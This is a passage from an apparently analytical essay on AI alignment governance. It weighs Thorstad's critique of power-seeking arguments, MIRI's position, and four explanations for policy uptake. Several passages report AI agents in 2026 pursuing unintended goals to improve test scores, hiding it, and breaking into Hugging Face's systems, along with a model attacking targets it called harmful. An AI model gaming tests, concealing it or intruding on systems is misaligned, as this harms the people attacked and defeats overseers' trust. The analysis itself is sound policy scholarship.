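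Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, an agent does better by keeping its options open under most possible goals. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it may stay. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two places in six ways, and shutdown has the highest value in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that cares about the long run does better by staying on.

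Thorstad accepts the theorem but denies that it predicts how real systems will behave, because developers do not pick a system's values by shuffling numbers. A decent person's wish to help an old woman cross the street is not a matter of luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

Thorstad also objects that the same counting can predict harmless agents. Suppose engineers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the highest-valued state is in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. So if such counting predicts behaviour, engineers can easily make agents harmless, and if it doesn't, it cannot show that agents will resist being switched off.

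Thorstad also doubts that training would produce goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe, because language models understand what people mean. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is the weakest part of the case, because a good answer shows that a model knows what people want, but not that it will act on that knowledge. When researchers at the British institute examined Claude Mythos 5, it often attacked targets in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

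*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's opposing view. It argues that a superintelligent system is very likely to pursue goals, and very likely to pursue the wrong ones, so human extinction is the expected result of building one with anything like current methods. The incidents of 2026 support a small part of this argument, since agents did pursue unintended goals and tried to hide it. But OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better test score. Nothing they did shows that such systems would try to take power from humanity, so the gap Thorstad identifies remains.

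A better reply is that most existing policy does not depend on the third claim. Even a limited loss of control would be bad enough to justify tests, incident reports and emergency plans, which cost little compared with the damage. Thorstad's criticism is much stronger against a moratorium on advanced AI, which would be very costly and which its supporters defend mainly by citing the risk of extinction. Even there, Thorstad shows only that the leading arguments fail to establish a catastrophe, not that one is unlikely.

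### Whether "alignment" has become too broad

Another objection is that "alignment" now covers so much that the term no longer helps researchers decide what to work on. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, for example, applies the term to institutions as well as machines. A system can do what its operator wants and still increase inequality, so Wa Nkongolo wants to align the system, the organisation that runs it and the institutions around both with public values. In this sense, a company and its recommendation algorithm are together misaligned if the business model harms the public, even if the algorithm works perfectly.

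A machine learning researcher can experiment with a cleaning robot's scoring rule but has little influence over a company's business model. If both are alignment problems, a funder could support almost any project under that name and would struggle to say whether it had succeeded. Governments have also broadened the term. In 2025 the White House wanted to test Chinese models for "alignment" with Communist Party talking points, which is unrelated to whether anyone could control the models.

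In practice, few researchers choose what to work on based on the word "alignment" alone. The Singapore reports list specific problems, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* uses "alignment" only for the technical problem of keeping highly capable systems compatible with human values, even in the worst conditions. The broader definition also keeps people asking whose intentions a system should follow, which the practical definition leaves to the developer.

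The vagueness is more harmful in official texts. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration warned of control problems "relating to alignment with human intent" but did not define the phrase, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular model has the problem.

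## Why governments took alignment up: the explanations compared

In 2016 the White House thought that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Ten years later the Security Council was debating them, and companies in Europe and California had legal duties concerning loss of control. Studies of this change offer four main explanations. All of them may be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

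- If an expert network persuaded officials, its ideas should appear in policy before any accident makes them urgent, and mostly where its members have access.
- If events opened the way, governments should act soon after a shock and lose interest when no other follows.
- If officials came to see AI as a security issue, security agencies should take charge of it and governments should be willing to use exceptional powers.
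- If the policy suited powerful interests, it should ask little of the leading companies and shrink when they object.

### An expert network persuaded officials

Ahmed and colleagues showed how the AI safety community recruits and keeps its members, but not whether it changed any official's mind. The best evidence on that question concerns money and jobs. The community's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in October 2023 that its grants were paying for fellows who worked on AI at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and with committees in both houses of Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, had placed them. That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that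 had received more than $15 million from the same funder that year, had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI.

Some researchers took public roles. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", became head of AI safety at the American testing institute in April 2024, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British one. Yoshua Bengio has led the international scientific report and helped write the European code, and he now co-chairs the UN panel.

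Most of this is evidence of access, which is easier to show than persuasion. A senator who accepts a fellow to work on AI risk may already be worried about it, and ministers hired alignment researchers partly because few other people could test the models. The RAND case is stronger because it connects the funder to people who helped write a particular text.

The network is also small. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the summer of 2026 by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, puts AI safety governance at about 500 people in 45 non-technical organisations. It counts 40 members of Congress (7%) who had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three who would push for safety even if it hurt them. Of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue, 518 contained "cyber",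 15 "superintelligence" and one "takeover". The essay's writer wants funders to pay for more advocacy, and so has a reason to stress how little there is, and a submission could discuss losing control of AI without using those words. Even so, the numbers are low for a network that is supposed to have captured the agenda.

Even such a small group of experts could matter a great deal when officials needed technical language that hardly anyone else could supply, but they have been much better at getting risks described than at getting development restrained. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) found that officials in the United States, Britain, the EU and, to a lesser extent, Japan shared concerns that began in this community. It also pointed out that the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium had not slowed the technology. Kalish similarly concluded that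 rivalry between Washington and Beijing kept the experts from lasting influence.

### Events opened the way

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue up the agenda. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), adds that such events concentrate harm and hold attention long enough to weaken resistance to change. Its examples include the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international agreements on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to new rules for banks.

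Unlike Chernobyl, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 caused no concentrated harm, but it let ministers try the technology for themselves. British policy did not change at once. The White Paper of March 2023 still treated existential risk as an entry in a risk register, and the change came only after GPT-4, the open letters and the meeting with company heads. ChatGPT's release made people ask what AI might do next, and researchers and companies already had an answer.

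The incidents of 2026 were the reverse. OpenAI's agents really did break into another company's systems, so nobody had to imagine the danger, but the damage was limited. Wilkinson and colleagues had written in March that the loss of control over an AI system was one kind of crisis that might break the deadlock over international rules. They list four things that decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance, and the attack on Hugging Face can be checked against each:

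- **How people frame it.** The UN panel presented the attack as a warning about all advanced agents, while critics such as Higgins saw a company that had neglected ordinary security.
- **Whether someone has legitimate authority to act.** OpenAI controlled most of the evidence, and several American bodies opened separate inquiries.
- **Whether channels for coordination exist.** The UN panel did, and it published an analysis within ten weeks of the attack's peak.
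- **Whether the main players' incentives agree.** They did not, because the United States opposed any global authority over AI.

By this account, the incident should have led to much discussion and few rules, and by early December it had. But Wilkinson and colleagues were too pessimistic in one respect. They recommended diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War hotlines, and the United States and China agreed to set one up after incidents much smaller than the crises in the report.

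Events explain the laws less well. New York and California acted in 2025 without any comparable accident, and the governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, two days before the main attack on Hugging Face began. A shock can also push governments the other way. In January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit dropped the subject of control, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and unexpectedly capable model, which many American politicians took as a reason to speed up.

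### AI became a security issue

Securitisation theory, which international relations scholars developed in the 1990s, holds that people establish through argument what counts as a security issue. A speaker with some authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something the audience values, such as a nation. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that it could not justify in ordinary politics. Researchers who use the theory examine who made the claim, who believed it and what it allowed the government to do, without judging whether the danger is real.

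In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (*Revista de Estudios Sociales*, 2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They coded passages by theme and found two ways of talking about security. In one, an enemy threatens the country and the government must act urgently. In the other, diffuse risks call for steady precautions.

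Two official documents show the contrast. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentions China 696 times. Militarisation accounts for 10.7% of its coded passages and regulation for 3.3%. In Biden's 2023 executive order, militarisation accounts for 1.6% and regulation for 20.3%.

Most of the technical organisations, by contrast, wanted to protect humanity as a whole, which the theory calls macrosecuritisation. The 2023 extinction statement treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear war. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety also spoke of catastrophe, but asked for long-term management rather than emergency powers.

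Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that protecting one nation sometimes protects everyone. If the American government makes companies guard their models' weights against Chinese spies, terrorists will find the weights harder to steal too. But they warn that a government that mainly fears losing a race will take more risks to win it. It might even attack a rival's data centres to stop the rival from first building a system that would give it a decisive advantage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore prefer managing risks to naming enemies, and point out that many proposed rules, such as reporting test results, are already normal for medicines and aircraft.

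The study covers one country, and its government texts were chosen because they explicitly discussed security or risk, so it cannot show how common such language is in AI policy generally. It suggests that threat language was more common under Trump's first administration and risk language under Biden, but calls this inconclusive.

Security better explains why government work on alignment survived than why it began. British officials wrote about non-aligned systems in 2021, when a small policy unit was responsible for the subject. After 2025, when safety had become unpopular in Washington and several other capitals, describing their work as "security" kept the testing institutes open. Alignment research continued at the British institute, but apparently not at the American one.

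Governments have also used few exceptional powers. Biden relied on a 1950 defence law, but only to make companies report. The nearest thing to an emergency measure was a White House request in September 2026 that companies hold new models back from British testers. That request put national security ahead of a joint effort to find dangers to both countries.

### It suited powerful interests

Ulnicane's *Governance fix for generative AI?* compares Bletchley with the first G7 and OECD work on generative AI, and also finds that a few developed countries dominated these initiatives. Ulnicane calls the result a "governance fix", after the "technological fix", the belief that engineering can solve a social problem quickly and cheaply. In a governance fix, experts write rules without public debate about what the technology is for. Ulnicane argues that this technical approach lets companies promote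 their own interests and lets politicians put off harder choices. The paper calls for governments to counter the companies' power by giving the public a real part in decisions.

This describes whom the early initiatives suited, but those people may have done nothing to bring them about. Lobbying records help show who was trying to influence policy. The CeSIA essay cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels grew by more than half in four years and reached $175 million in 2025.

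In Washington, lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet $5.3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found another spike in the third quarter, as regulation began to look more likely.

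The companies differed in what they asked for. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and export controls, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The split is clearest in the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which two networks of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums) supported opposite policies. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

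| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal freeze on state laws |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists, with $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, which gave $20 million to a related non-profit in February 2026; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, with $1 million |
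| New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in June. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could claim that voters had endorsed its position.

Groups campaigning for more regulation also had money. By June, they had spent nearly $28 million, while groups that wanted fewer safety rules had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few rich individuals had given political groups over $180 million by September.

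The two networks got little for their spending. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, but a group can achieve that by backing likely winners. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, at a time of public anger about data centres and jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan adds that most Republicans backed by either network lost, and that Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

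The election money also came too late to explain why governments took up alignment, since Leading the Future began only in August 2025. Industry interests do much better at explaining what governments left out. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after intense lobbying, New York cut its fines, and every company at Seoul set its own thresholds. Most duties in the state laws fall only on the largest developers, which counts against the common suspicion that the largest firms wanted rules to burden smaller competitors.

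### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Many critics who stress companies' interests also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The editors of *Nature* made the best-known version of this argument in 2023, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

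Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent effect of this kind on the public in three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group read no headlines, and every other participant read five of a single kind. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

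The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign that these headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second study, where participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear again in the larger third study.

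The experiments used a single set of headlines, which only weakly imitates years of news coverage. The more important limitation is that officials' time and money, unlike public concern, have a fixed total. A parliamentary committee with ten free days cannot spend eight on frontier AI and eight on welfare, and a ministry that gives £100 million to one institute has that much less for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

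*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separately considers whether talk of existential risk made legislators concentrate on future AI systems and whether that would stop them from dealing with current ones. It finds the charge of distraction largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown. But that attention might have grown more without talk of existential risk, and nobody knows whether it would have.

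The six cases provide a rough test of whether the two concerns compete. The concerns have mostly risen and fallen together, whereas competition should make one gain when the other loses. Biden's order covered civil rights as well as systems that evade control, and Trump cancelled both parts. The organisers in Paris dropped extreme risks, and delegates heard little about existing harms either. The European code includes both discrimination and loss of control. This suggests that a government's general willingness to regulate matters more than the rivalry between the two concerns. Competition was more visible over small, fixed resources, such as the 150 places at Bletchley Park and the agenda of the British institute, which narrowed its work on social harms in 2025.

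Voters give politicians little reason to emphasize extinction over other AI risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern about AI than extinction did.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers compete for money and attention even where their problems overlap. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. They found the familiar contrast between ethics' focus on present harms and safety's focus on anticipated ones, but both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They also describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the two groups share a venue without engaging with each other. The Bletchley Declaration, which gave each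 set of concerns its own paragraph, is a good example.

### Three stories about the future

Another version of the distraction charge concerns what people can imagine governments doing. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, which predicts that a superintelligence will wipe out humanity; Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which calls for technology to advance as fast as possible; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. The paper examines what future each text describes, whose values it favours, what role it gives to science, and how much people can still change.

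MIRI wants an international "off switch" for superintelligence, Andreessen wants markets free of regulators, and DAIR wants communities to shape AI and to be able to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that, despite these differences, all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed solution, and that this crowds out gradual policies that officials could adjust as they learn. They see the same habit in official rules, such as the American threshold of 10^26 calculations, which is based on the assumption that more computing power means more danger.

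The charge of determinism is too strong, because a warning that something bad will happen unless people act assumes that they can act. One manifesto is also weak evidence of what a whole camp believes, and MIRI's expresses far more certainty of disaster than most alignment research does. But the comparison is useful for judging the other explanations, because Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. Andreessen later put $25 million into an election network, which suggests one route.

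### The six cases side by side

The ratings in this table are judgements about how much each explanation accounts for, including the limits on what governments did.

| Case | Expert network | Events | Security | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in 2023 | Strong: researchers joined the taskforce | Strong: the change followed ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Partial: a threat to humanity, but no exceptional powers | Partial: safety as a condition of growth |
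| Testing institutes | Strong: researchers design the tests | Partial: founded after ChatGPT | Strong: the institutes survived under new names | Partial: companies control access |
| Summits and scientific report | Strong for the report, weak for the later summits | Partial: interest faded without a new shock | Weak | Strong: investment and voluntary promises |
| European and state law | Strong: researchers helped to draft or sponsor texts | Partial: important in Brussels, less so in the states | Weak: mostly ordinary regulation | Strong on what legislators removed |
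| Washington and Beijing | Partial: scientists' warnings preceded official ones | Partial: a near miss at sea may have helped the incident channel | Strong | Strong in Washington |
| United Nations | Strong: Bengio briefed the Council and co-chairs the panel | Strong: the incidents of 2026 | Partial: a security forum that took no decision | Partial: the United States resisted global rules |

The expert network explains the six cases best, but the cases are not independent. Bengio appears in most of them, and European legislators took their phrase about "alignment with human intent" from a declaration that Britain had negotiated. Once one government had adopted the researchers' language, others could copy it without being persuaded by any researcher.

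In all six cases, officials took up tests, reports, research and talks, which let companies keep building more capable systems. No government has adopted a general limit on capability, although the signatories of the pause letter asked for one and Bengio has since asked for licensing. Experts and companies disagreed most about limiting capability, and the experts got the least of what they wanted on that issue.

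The cases differ most in whether they produced binding rules, and the strength of a government's alarm does not explain the difference. Britain's government was the most alarmed in 2023, but the country still has no frontier AI law. The EU had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021, so it could add duties for general-purpose models to an existing bill. California had a senator willing to introduce a second bill after a veto, and New York and Illinois could borrow from California's text. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly found that crises in other industries led to better rules if the institutions to carry them out already existed.
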